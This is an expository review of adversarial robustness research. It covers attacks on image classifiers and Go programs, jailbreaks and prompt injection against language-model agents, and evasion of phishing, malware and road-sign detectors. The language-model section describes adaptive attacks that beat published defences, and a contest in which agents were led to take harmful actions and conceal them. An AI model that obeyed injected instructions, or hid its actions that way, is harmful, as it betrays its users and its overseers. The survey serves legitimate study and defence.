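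If a defence uses a filter that hides the slopes, an attacker can compute them from a smooth approximation of the filter. If it relies on randomness, the attacker can average the slopes over many random draws. With such methods, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not hide the slopes. Its error under attack on CIFAR-10 was 53%, which is poor for pictures with only ten classes, but the result held up. In the same year, Athalye and Carlini (2018) used existing techniques to raise the error of two more published defences under attack to 100%, in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*.

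Developers had often tested their defences against attackers who did not know about them. A fair test needs an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Even then, Athalye and colleagues point out that the defender has a harder task than the critic, because the defender has to rule out every attack and the critic needs only one that works. Failed attacks cannot prove that none will succeed, so the credibility of a defence outside the certified methods depends on how hard people have tried to break it.

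### Scores on the standard tests

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, addresses part of this problem by running the same four attack methods, together called AutoAttack, on every defended image classifier. The table gives the results Bunzel reported in July 2026 for the most robust network on each of three datasets. The last column shows the most accurate undefended network.

| Dataset | Largest change per value | Clean error | Attacked error | Clean error of best conventional network |
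|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 6.4% | 24.7% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 24.9% | 55.2% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 21.2% | 37.9% | 9.0% |

The newest entry on the leaderboard is from 2024. Zaremba and colleagues cite a better ImageNet result that isn't on it. That network's error rate was 29% under attack and about 16% on unaltered images. It has about a billion weights, and its developers trained it on about five billion examples.

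These figures are lower bounds, and the choice of attack can change them noticeably. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) re-tested defended ImageNet networks on 1,000 pictures. One network misclassified 51.6% of them under a single 100-step gradient attack and 57.6% under AutoAttack.

Zaremba and colleagues quote a 2024 talk in which Nicholas Carlini, who helped to break many of these defences, said that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". This is too harsh a judgement of the work on small perturbations. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the lowest error rate under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 56% to 29% in six years. But they also found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it does ordinary training.

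Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much larger networks and more data could reduce errors under attack. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic pictures, then fitted formulas relating the loss to the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. They used the formulas to train a network with an error rate of 26% on attacked pictures, a record at the time. They also predicted from the formulas that this error rate would level off at about 10%, however much computation anyone used. People in a small study also got about 10% of such pictures wrong, because those pictures no longer looked like their original label. Some of the remaining error therefore comes from test pictures whose labels no longer fit.

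Reaching that human level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 25,000 high-end processors 3,000 years. Their best network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations, roughly a billionth as many. Any practical solution will need better methods as well as more hardware.

### Does greater ability bring robustness?

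An experiment with artificial data suggests that networks may remain fragile even as they become better at their ordinary tasks. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a later version of *Adversarial Spheres*, trained networks to tell which of two spheres a point lay on. The spheres had the same centre, radii of 1 and 1.3, and 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, one network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. An attack that moved points along the surface of their own sphere still found errors, on average only 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* reports that the test error in this work was below one in 100 million, but that an attacker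 could still find errors reliably.

In the same experiments, a simpler network whose form suited the problem learned a perfect boundary from unlimited fresh data and had no adversarial examples. With only one million training points, the network did have adversarial examples, although its ordinary error rate remained too low to measure. They appeared even when the network began ordinary training from a perfect solution, because such training lowers the average loss and can make the worst case worse in the process.

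The best programs for the board game Go are far stronger than any human player, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that an attacking program could beat them by exploiting their blind spots. The attacking program won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source program, even though amateurs could beat it. It won mainly by leading KataGo to form a ring of stones that could be captured. KataGo did not detect this danger, which people can easily learn to avoid.

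Go should be an easy place to repair such a weakness. Players have a limited set of legal moves, and there is no built-in conflict between playing well against ordinary opponents and playing well against attackers. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- *Training on examples of the attack.* KataGo's developer added positions based on the ring attack to its training. The defended program never lost to the original attacker. After further training, using 8% of the computation spent on the defended program, the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation of its old strategy.
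- *Repeated rounds of attack and defence.* The team alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. A new attacker then won 81% of games against the final defender when the defender examined 512 positions per move, and training this attacker took less than 5% of the defender's computation.
- *A different kind of network.* The team built a strong Go program on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo's network. An adapted attacker won 78% of games against it.

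The defences did have some effect. When the defender from the nine rounds examined 4,096 positions per move, the new attacker won only 4% of games. But the last attacker trained during those rounds still won 42% when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, but the defences did not work against variations that look almost the same to a person. They suggest that training against a much larger collection of attacks might work. The obstacle is the computation needed to find those attacks, which in their experiment was 18 times the amount used to train the defender.

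### Tests of language-model defences

Attacks on language models mostly use words rather than small changes to pixels. In a jailbreak, a user writes prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. In prompt injection, someone hides text in an email, web page or file, and a model that processes the text follows it as an instruction. Prompt injection is particularly dangerous for agents, which are models that can act through tools such as a browser or an email account.

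Models can become more robust by reasoning longer before they answer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. On tasks with an unambiguous rule, attacks usually succeeded less often as the models reasoned longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. This defence requires no knowledge of the attack, and it also improves ordinary performance. It was less reliable when the rule was vague, because attackers could often word a request so that it did not clearly break the rule.

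Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models can also benefit from extra inference-time computation, but that longer reasoning made models less robust if attackers could see the reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most when a model is already robust, so it probably works better alongside robust training than in place of it.

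Defences built for language models have mostly failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence, as image defences did before them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these defences with adaptive attacks that used automated search, reinforcement learning, gradients and human testers. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

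Every type of defence failed against adaptive attacks. Two methods that restate or mark the user's instructions had allowed as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks to succeed, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Separate filters that screen text for attacks did little better, with success rates of 71% against one and over 90% against the other three. In a direct comparison on selected cases, automated search succeeded in 69% of them, while the human testers collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

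Later papers still report defences that fail under attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study that bypassed all eight of the prompt-injection defences it tested. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) treats an adaptive attacker as the necessary test, because defences that did well on fixed benchmarks have failed against one.

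*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack had to make the model take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in its final answer. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were at most slightly more robust, but the seventeenfold difference between the highest and lowest rates suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal.

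A low success rate offers limited protection if an attacker can keep trying. At 0.5% per attempt, about 140 independent attempts would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success. In the contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to exploit. However, participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often real ones succeed. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and Gray Swan had repeated the contest several times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

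### What is impossible and what nobody has yet achieved

Proofs that some kinds of robustness are impossible rest on restrictive assumptions. For example, the theorem linking ordinary error to robustness covers only data spread over spheres.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a "wrapper", which processes a prompt before a language model receives it, cannot eliminate every failure if it is continuous and preserves the model's usefulness. Continuous means that a small enough change to the prompt makes only a small change to the wrapper's output. Roughly, the wrapper should leave harmless prompts unchanged, and continuity then forces it to leave a prompt on the edge of the harmless region unchanged too, because that prompt has harmless neighbours. The proof does not seem to cover filters that refuse suspicious prompts outright, since their output changes abruptly, or changes to the model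 itself. The filters that Nasr and colleagues tested still failed, but their experiments do not show that every filter would.

These proofs do not rule out a network as robust as a person. People's error rate on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures is about 10%, compared with the leaderboard's 24.7%, so some system can do far better, even if no artificial one yet does. The perfect solution on the sphere data shows that a network can be free of adversarial examples on at least one high-dimensional task. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) belongs to a line of work in learning theory proving that certain classes of model can learn robustly from a limited number of examples, but this work does not supply a practical method for large networks.

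Comiter's claim that developers cannot patch adversarial fragility is therefore a fair description of current practice, but not an established law. An organisation choosing a system now should assume that a determined attacker with enough access will find errors, and should not count on a later update to remove them. It can still make attacks harder. In Go, the attacker that won only 4% of games against the more thorough defender had already used about 1,400 days of processor time. Such a defence might stop a shoplifter but not a foreign intelligence service, so its value depends on who the attackers are and how much effort they will make.

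## Do real attackers behave like the worst case?

Laboratory tests usually measure attacked error with an attacker who knows the network's weights and can change every value of the input, but must keep each change within a strict limit. Gilmer and colleagues raised the main objection to judging security by such tests. They looked at more than fifty papers on defences against small perturbations, many of which cited security as a motive, and could not match the attacker in those papers to a threat against any real system. Real attackers usually know less about the network, but they have more freedom in what they submit and often have an easier way to get what they want.

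### How much freedom does an attacker have?

In the standard laboratory test, the attacker receives a random picture from the test data and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues describe five degrees of freedom that an attacker might have instead:

| Kind of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person could detect | None found |
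| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A television advert that makes a voice assistant buy something |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Any object that gets a stolen phone to unlock by face recognition |

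The pirate has to start from a particular boxing match, but a spammer can write an advert from scratch, so there is no original to compare the spam with. It also matters who else sees or hears the input. People watching a pirated match want the pirate to succeed and will put up with odd cropping. The attack on the voice assistant needs more care only if someone in the room might become suspicious and the assistant doesn't confirm the order aloud.

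Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could see, and found none. Subtle changes can help an attacker deny the attack or keep using it for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one, or start from a different input. Limits on the size of a perturbation are also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most pictures it counts as a large perturbation.

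The usual tests therefore give attackers too little freedom over the input and, in many cases, too much knowledge of the network. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry. The conditions for the six most studied kinds of attack, including evasion, all occurred in practice. But researchers tended to assume more access than outsiders get and, for black-box attacks, often an impractical number of queries. So the attacked error measured in the laboratory could be higher or lower than the error real attackers would cause.

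### Easier ways to cause an error

Papers on adversarial examples often describe an attacker who makes small changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction could just knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. Knocking it over works in any light and from any angle, and it always succeeds because the car has no sign left to detect, whereas a subtle perturbation takes expertise in machine learning and may not work on the car's network. Designers of self-driving cars have to make them safe when signs are missing or misleading anyway, because stop signs blow over in the wind and some pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them.

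Other popular examples have the same problem. If a forger alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, a bank teller who looks at the image will see that the amounts don't match, whereas a traditional forgery might fool the teller too. A driver who wants to avoid fines can obscure the number plate.

An attacker may not need to alter anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the network gets one wrong. If the network's error rate on such inputs, called its clean error, is $e$, this takes $1/e$ attempts on average. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, the most robust network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a clean error of 6.4%, against 0.5% for the most accurate conventional network, so the attacker would need about 16 attempts against the first and 200 against the second. A defence that raises clean error therefore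 makes this attack easier, and many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed did raise it.

They found similar real cases among users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that checks whether a picture shows a hot dog. People with no apparent expertise fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, then posted the results on Twitter.

The test set attack works only for someone who can keep trying and doesn't care which input succeeds. But a wanted person has to get their own face past a camera, and a malware author needs a particular program to get through.

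Ian Goodfellow, who helped devise the one-step gradient attack and co-wrote this critique, disagreed with part of it. His co-authors argued that a network should become easier to attack only as its errors fill more of the space of possible inputs. In a separate passage of the same paper, Goodfellow replied that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. For security, it matters more whether errors are easy to find, whether many models share them and whether an attacker can repeat them. The one-step attack produces a single altered picture from each original. Together these pictures take up no volume in that space, yet most undefended networks get most of them wrong, so an attacker who knows the method does not have to find errors by chance.

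Goodfellow's point matters most for attacks made through software, where a program can apply the same method to a million files with almost no extra effort. It matters less for road signs, because the attacker has to visit every junction whether they put stickers on the signs or destroy them. Goodfellow also thought it too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended network's extra errors on clean inputs were worth accepting only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

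### What attackers did to a phishing detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in the records of a working security product that detects phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The product combines the results of several image classifiers, such as ones that recognise logos or find login forms, into a score. If the score is inconclusive, it sends the page to a human analyst.

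In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages. Its results were uncertain for 9,174 of the pages connected with the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. Two of the researchers inspected about 4,600 of these by eye, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The others they inspected were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo.

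The phishers used simple tricks on the 100 suspicious pages, sometimes several on one page. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. On 16 pages they left the name out altogether. One page had "Passwrd" in place of "Password". Phishers have used some of these methods for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image, and none of the methods requires computing a gradient.

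Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain how the attackers made these pages. A blurred logo could have come from an optimisation program, and only the attacker would know. A more serious problem is that they examined only pages the detector was uncertain about. If an attack had made the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless, the page would not have reached an analyst or entered the study. The results are therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common among the detector's partial failures, but much weaker evidence about its complete failures, which a skilled attacker would aim for.

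Such tricks sometimes work in laboratory tests. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) found that easy, realistic changes to phishing pages reduced detectors' performance by 3% to 10%, though the most realistic attacks did not affect some detectors.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), a team mostly from Microsoft, studied industry systems to which they had full access, some with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they agreed with Gilmer and colleagues that the small perturbations studied in the research literature were not a significant concern for these systems. Most relevant attackers could not make such changes, and none would have to keep their changes small. The team considered unsophisticated attacks more likely.

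### Why cheap methods usually win

An attack on a network in use has to get past the rest of the system too. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook stops spam in four layers:

1. The first layer looks for automated activity. This blocks scripts that send large numbers of queries, which many black-box attacks depend on.
2. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. The third looks at behaviour, such as how quickly the account acts and how it interacts with other users.
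4. The last examines the content of the post. It is where deep networks of the kind that researchers attack are most useful.

A spammer usually can't tell which layer of the system blocked them. The system may remove the post, ban the account, wait, or ask for proof that the user is human, and it may respond differently to the same post at different times. This makes it hard to improve an attack by watching how the system reacts. In the systems Evtimov and colleagues studied, attacks seldom succeeded on the first try, even when the attacker knew the software and the model's weights thoroughly. The team therefore suggests cutting off anyone who submits several suspicious inputs.

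Extra layers can also introduce weaknesses. Evtimov and colleagues often found the flaw in the code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model let an invalid input through, the next had to process a kind of data it wasn't designed to handle.

The cost of an attack includes the attacker's time, which researchers often leave out. Apruzzese and colleagues illustrate this with a contest in 2021, in which entrants received ten phishing pages and had to change the code of each one so that it looked the same but evaded seven detectors. They could query the detectors as often as they liked, but the number of queries decided the ranking between teams that did equally well. Four teams evaded every detector with every page:

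| Place | Queries | What is known about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two specialists from the security company Kaspersky, who finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Method unpublished |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries, the usual measure of how much effort an attack takes. But they needed a lot of expertise in web code, and they took 30 days longer than the person in third place, partly because they were waiting to see how many queries their rivals would use. They had first planned to build a copy of the detectors and attack that, but dropped the plan because it would have taken too many queries. A criminal who didn't care about queries might have preferred that automated approach.

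The economic argument is easier to see with a formula. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability $p$, that each success is worth $B$, and that each attempt costs $c$. If developing the method costs $C$, then using it $n$ times brings an expected profit of

$$n(pB-c)-C .$$

In an invented example, each phishing page costs £1 to put online and earns £100 if it succeeds. Blurring the logo works one time in ten and costs nothing to develop, so the average profit is £9 per page. A gradient attack works half the time, which raises the average profit to £49 per page, but it costs £20,000 to develop. The gradient attack is therefore more profitable only for an attacker who plans more than 500 pages. If new tools cut the development cost to £2,000, that threshold falls to 50 pages.

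Apruzzese and colleagues quote a related point from Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos. Berlin argued that the main expense for criminals using adversarial examples is engineering a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them, rather than the optimisation. He also asked why a company should give priority to adversarial examples when more common attacks already get past its detectors. Focusing on the common attacks is a sensible way to spend a limited security budget, but Berlin's reasoning implies that the priority should change if the engineering becomes cheap.

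AI tools are already making some of this engineering cheaper. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites CVE-Genie, a system in which AI agents set up vulnerable software and write a program to exploit it. CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of 841 publicly listed software flaws at an average cost of $2.77. These were ordinary programming flaws that someone had already found and described, so the result doesn't directly show that criminals can now produce adversarial examples cheaply. But it makes it risky to assume that the need for skilled labour will keep protecting systems as it did in 2022.

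A system's design can also make a gradient attack the easiest option. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) accept that there are very few known cases of real attackers using gradients to do harm, but they describe a system where doing so would have made sense. Gmail uses a small network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to a suitable malware scanner. Disguising malware well enough to fool the right scanner takes a lot of work. It is easier to fool Magika into sending the file to a scanner meant for another file type.

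Google had published Magika's weights and was using the same ones in Gmail, which made a white-box attack possible. Changing 13 bytes of a file misled the network 90% of the time, and the team confirmed that it could get malware samples past the whole system. It then developed a defence, which Google has adopted, that limited attackers to a 20% success rate even when they changed 50 bytes. The team sent malware only to itself, so this was not a real attack, but it is a counterexample to the idea that attackers always have an easier option than computing a gradient.

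### Do incident records show any change?

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm caused by AI systems, mainly from journalists, researchers and users. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In slides for a 2023 conference talk, they went further and reported that they had found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. That finding covers only the database, and Grosse and colleagues mention earlier research in which practitioners had reported evasion attacks on their systems.

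By March 2026 the database had grown to 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Much of the recent material concerns people using AI to deceive others. The news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents in 2025, 179 of which involved deepfakes (TechRound, 2026). A tracker at MIT, which uses a language model to classify the database, shows that fraud and manipulation made up a growing share of each year's incidents between 2021 and 2025, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell. We can learn little about adversarial examples from this trend, because the latter category also includes ordinary failures, and a falling share of a growing total could still mean more cases.

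Specialists in network security have not reported a change either. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a system that detects intruders from their network traffic. The paper shows that researchers still hold this view, but it adds no new evidence for it.

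AI agents are a newer target, and researchers have studied their failures more closely. Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, including both researchers' demonstrations and cases of real harm. Of the 72 incidents that caused real harm, 62 had no attacker. Typically, an agent did what its task required but overlooked an ordinary hazard. For example, a coding agent ran tests without noticing that they used the live website's database. At most ten of the 72 incidents involved an attacker. This small number probably has more to do with attackers' choices or poor reporting than with the strength of the models, since every model in Gray Swan's public contest was vulnerable to prompt injection.

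OECD's *AI Adoption Drives Surge in Cloud Security Attacks, Report Finds* (2025) summarises a report by Palo Alto Networks, a company that sells security products. In that report, 99% of surveyed organisations had experienced attacks on their AI systems within a year. This figure can't be used to estimate how common adversarial examples are, because an "attack on an AI system" can include stealing a password or breaking into the server the system runs on.

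### How much does the lack of reports prove?

A lack of reports is good evidence only if attacks would normally lead to reports, and some attacks are more likely to be reported than others. If a network mistakes one person for another, someone may complain. But if it overlooks a malicious file, the victim may notice the damage months later and never learn that a detector had examined the file. Even when a company discovers the evasion, it has to work out whether the attacker used a gradient or made a lucky guess. In a poster, Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods to determine this, and concede that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

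Companies also make it hard for outsiders to report weaknesses. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. Only 18% explicitly mentioned problems specific to AI. Their policies mentioned adversarial examples five times, once to exclude them. Public reports are not always accurate either. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records after checking them against more detailed sources.

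Still, the lack of reported gradient attacks supports the view that they were rare among ordinary criminals, who make many attempts and often get caught. The phishing study found plenty of evasion by simple methods, so its analysts could recognize at least some attacks. If many criminals had been using gradient attacks, some would probably have made mistakes and left strange-looking pages. *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (2024) also acknowledges that AI security incidents do not yet seem widespread, and describes this as a good time to start recording them properly. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence about a capable attacker who chooses one target and has every reason to keep the method secret.

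### Does it matter if the attacks are simple?

Gilmer and colleagues criticised research that defended against the wrong attacks, and they wanted defences against the ones people really use. They did not conclude that organisations need not worry about fragility, as the objection is sometimes taken to mean. Their definition of an adversarial example is broad enough to include a phishing page with a blurred logo, because someone designed it to make a model err. If blurring a logo is enough to defeat a phishing detector, far more people can do it than if they had to understand the detector's gradients. Evtimov and colleagues considered the simple attacks "just as hard to defend against" as the sophisticated ones.

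How much a simple attack counts against deploying a network depends on what the network would replace. Knocking over a stop sign endangers human drivers too, so the attack is little reason to prefer them to a self-driving car. But most people would recognise a slightly blurred company logo, so a detector that fails to recognise one has a weakness that a human reviewer would not have, and this counts against using it alone.

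Whether a system must withstand the worst case also depends on whether its defender can tolerate mistakes and learn from them. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to move first, because the defender can then train a new model on the attacks. They praise an early spam filter built to withstand the deliberate misspellings that spammers were using at the time. The filter was not secure against every possible message, but it didn't have to be, since each spam email that got through did little harm and gave the designers another example to learn from. If a system protects a power station or searches for a would-be assassin, the defender may not get the chance to correct a mistake.

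Most of the evidence about real attackers comes from spam, phishing and malware, where each success is worth little and attackers make their money from volume. In high-stakes settings, a single success can be worth enough to justify an expensive attack. In the invented example, the gradient attack was worth developing only for someone who planned at least 500 pages. If each success were worth £1 million instead of £100, a single attempt would have an expected profit of about £100,000 with the blurred logo and about £480,000 with the gradient attack, after the £20,000 development cost.

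## How do attacks fare against systems in use?

Attacks that work well on a research model often do much worse against a product that uses a similar model. The product may compress a picture before its network processes it, take many images of the same object, or hide its network's outputs from outsiders. These obstacles vary between systems, and some products have weaknesses that a test of the model alone would miss.

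### Stickers on road signs

Many new cars use a camera and a neural network to recognise road signs and show them on the dashboard. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether stickers could hide signs from four such cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They chose three published attacks that had already hidden real signs from networks other than those used to design the attacks.

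The researchers could not inspect the cars' software, so they relied on transfer attacks. They designed each sticker on one of two public networks, put it on a real sign, and drove past it three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

Two of the four cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limits, with one car doing both. The study tested 30 combinations of attack, public network, car and sign, and 28 had no effect, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar networks. One attack had a published success rate of 89.8%, and its inventors had also fooled a commercial car with it, but it failed against all four cars in this study.

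| Car and sign | Does the car remember the sign? | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Both successful attacks, one of which had a published success rate of only 18.9%, hid the stop sign from car 2 in every run. The 6.67% figure is therefore an average over cars and stickers, and it doesn't give the risk to any particular driver. An attacker who borrows or rents a car, as the researchers did, can find out which sticker works on it and use only that one.

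Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four brands.

### What a car's memory does to an attack

Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed it. The team tested this by showing each car a sign for one to three seconds, removing it, waiting for up to a minute and then driving past the empty spot. The cars with a memory still responded as if the sign were there. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to fool it at every moment when it could recognise the sign, because the car remembers the sign after a single correct detection. For the same reason, an attacker only has to succeed once to make a false sign appear.

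Suppose that a car has $m$ chances to recognise a sign, and that an attack works with probability $f$ at each of them, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden})=f^{\,m},\qquad P(\text{false sign appears})=1-(1-f)^m .$$

If a car has ten chances to register a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall with probability $0.9^{10}\approx 35\%$. A false sign that registers only 10% of the time at each chance succeeds with probability $1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$. Ten chances is plausible because a car at 25 mph covers the last 30 metres before a sign in about 2.7 seconds, which is enough for about ten if it needs a quarter of a second to memorise a sign. Wang and colleagues knew only that one second was enough, and they used two to five chances in their illustrations. With five chances, the hiding attack succeeds 59% of the time and the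 false sign 41%.

In practice the chances are not independent, because the sticker and the lighting stay the same throughout. If success at one moment guaranteed success at all the others, the hiding attack's overall chance of success would stay at 90% and the false sign's at 10%. In the car park, every combination either worked all three times or failed all three times. This suggests the outcome depended more on how well the sticker suited the car than on luck from moment to moment.

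Researchers usually score an attack by averaging its success over a range of distances, which conceals the effect of memory. The team rescored the three hiding attacks in a white-box setting, on the kinds of public network their inventors had designed them for. One attack hid a stop sign from the network 47.5% of the time on average, but only 3.1% of the time when the camera was 15 to 20 metres away. A car with a memory would almost always recognise the sign at that distance and remember it, so the estimated success rate fell to 5.2%. The rates for the other two attacks fell from 56.8% to 6.6% and from 87.1% to 45.1%.

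Memory, which Wang and colleagues call a "potential" major factor, probably explains only part of the cars' resistance. Car 1 had no memory for signs but withstood all six attacks, while the car that two attacks defeated did have one. The cars' networks may also differ too much from the public ones for most stickers to transfer.

The team did not test false signs on the cars, but its calculations suggest that they would be harder to resist than hiding attacks. One earlier paper had proposed both a hiding attack and a false sign. Against six public networks that the attacker had not used, the team estimated success rates of 12% for the hiding attack and 64% for the false sign, allowing for memory. If a car acts on signs automatically, a false one could make it brake unexpectedly.

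### Image recognition in the cloud

Companies can also rent image recognition from a cloud provider. Outsiders can send pictures to such a service and read its answers, but they cannot inspect its network, so they must use what are called black-box attacks. Some of these had published success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Distributed Black-box Attack*, argue that most of the tests behind these figures gave the attacker unrealistic advantages. Researchers often altered a picture after shrinking it to the network's input size, which an outsider would not know. They also changed raw pixel values, whereas real services accept compressed files, and compression can erase part of a perturbation. One test even let the attacker submit brightness values outside the valid range.

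The team tried three attacks on 1,000 pictures, first against networks on its own computer and then through a cloud service. Two did worse in the cloud. The third succeeded only about 5% of the time in either setting, usually after using up its allowance of 1,000 queries. The team drew the same lesson in a 2025 workshop paper, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*. The team built the cloud service itself from public networks, so the experiment shows how compression and resizing hinder an attack but does not measure the security of any commercial service.

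Slow responses also hinder attackers, but only slightly. At half a second to two seconds per answer, 1,000 queries take between 8 and 33 minutes. Wu and colleagues found that an attacker who sends many queries at once can finish about five times sooner, with little effect on the success rate.

Much simpler changes had already worked against real services. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai by adding noise to images, rotating them and removing their colour. They report success rates of about 50% against Amazon's service and nearly 100% against the other three. The companies have had seven years to improve, so these rates don't show how the services perform now. But they are a reason not to treat the failure of a sophisticated attack as proof that a service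 is robust.

### The malware filter in Gmail

In the Gmail study, Nasr and colleagues attacked a complete product with its owner's permission. Magika, the network that helps to choose a malware scanner for each attachment, reads at most 1,536 bytes of any file. Changing 13 bytes fooled it 90% of the time and left the file usable. Changing five was enough if the file did not have to stay usable.

Other parts of Gmail made the attack harder. Gmail refuses any attachment whose name ends in ".exe", and it appears to send files ending in ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika would classify them. The team therefore had to remove the ending from its malicious PDF. It also started with a file that popular antivirus programs already missed. The altered file was delivered and opened normally on one version of Linux, but recipients on other computers might have had to restore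 the ending first. The 90% success rate therefore applies to Magika, and the attack on Gmail as a whole was demonstrated only once, under favourable conditions.

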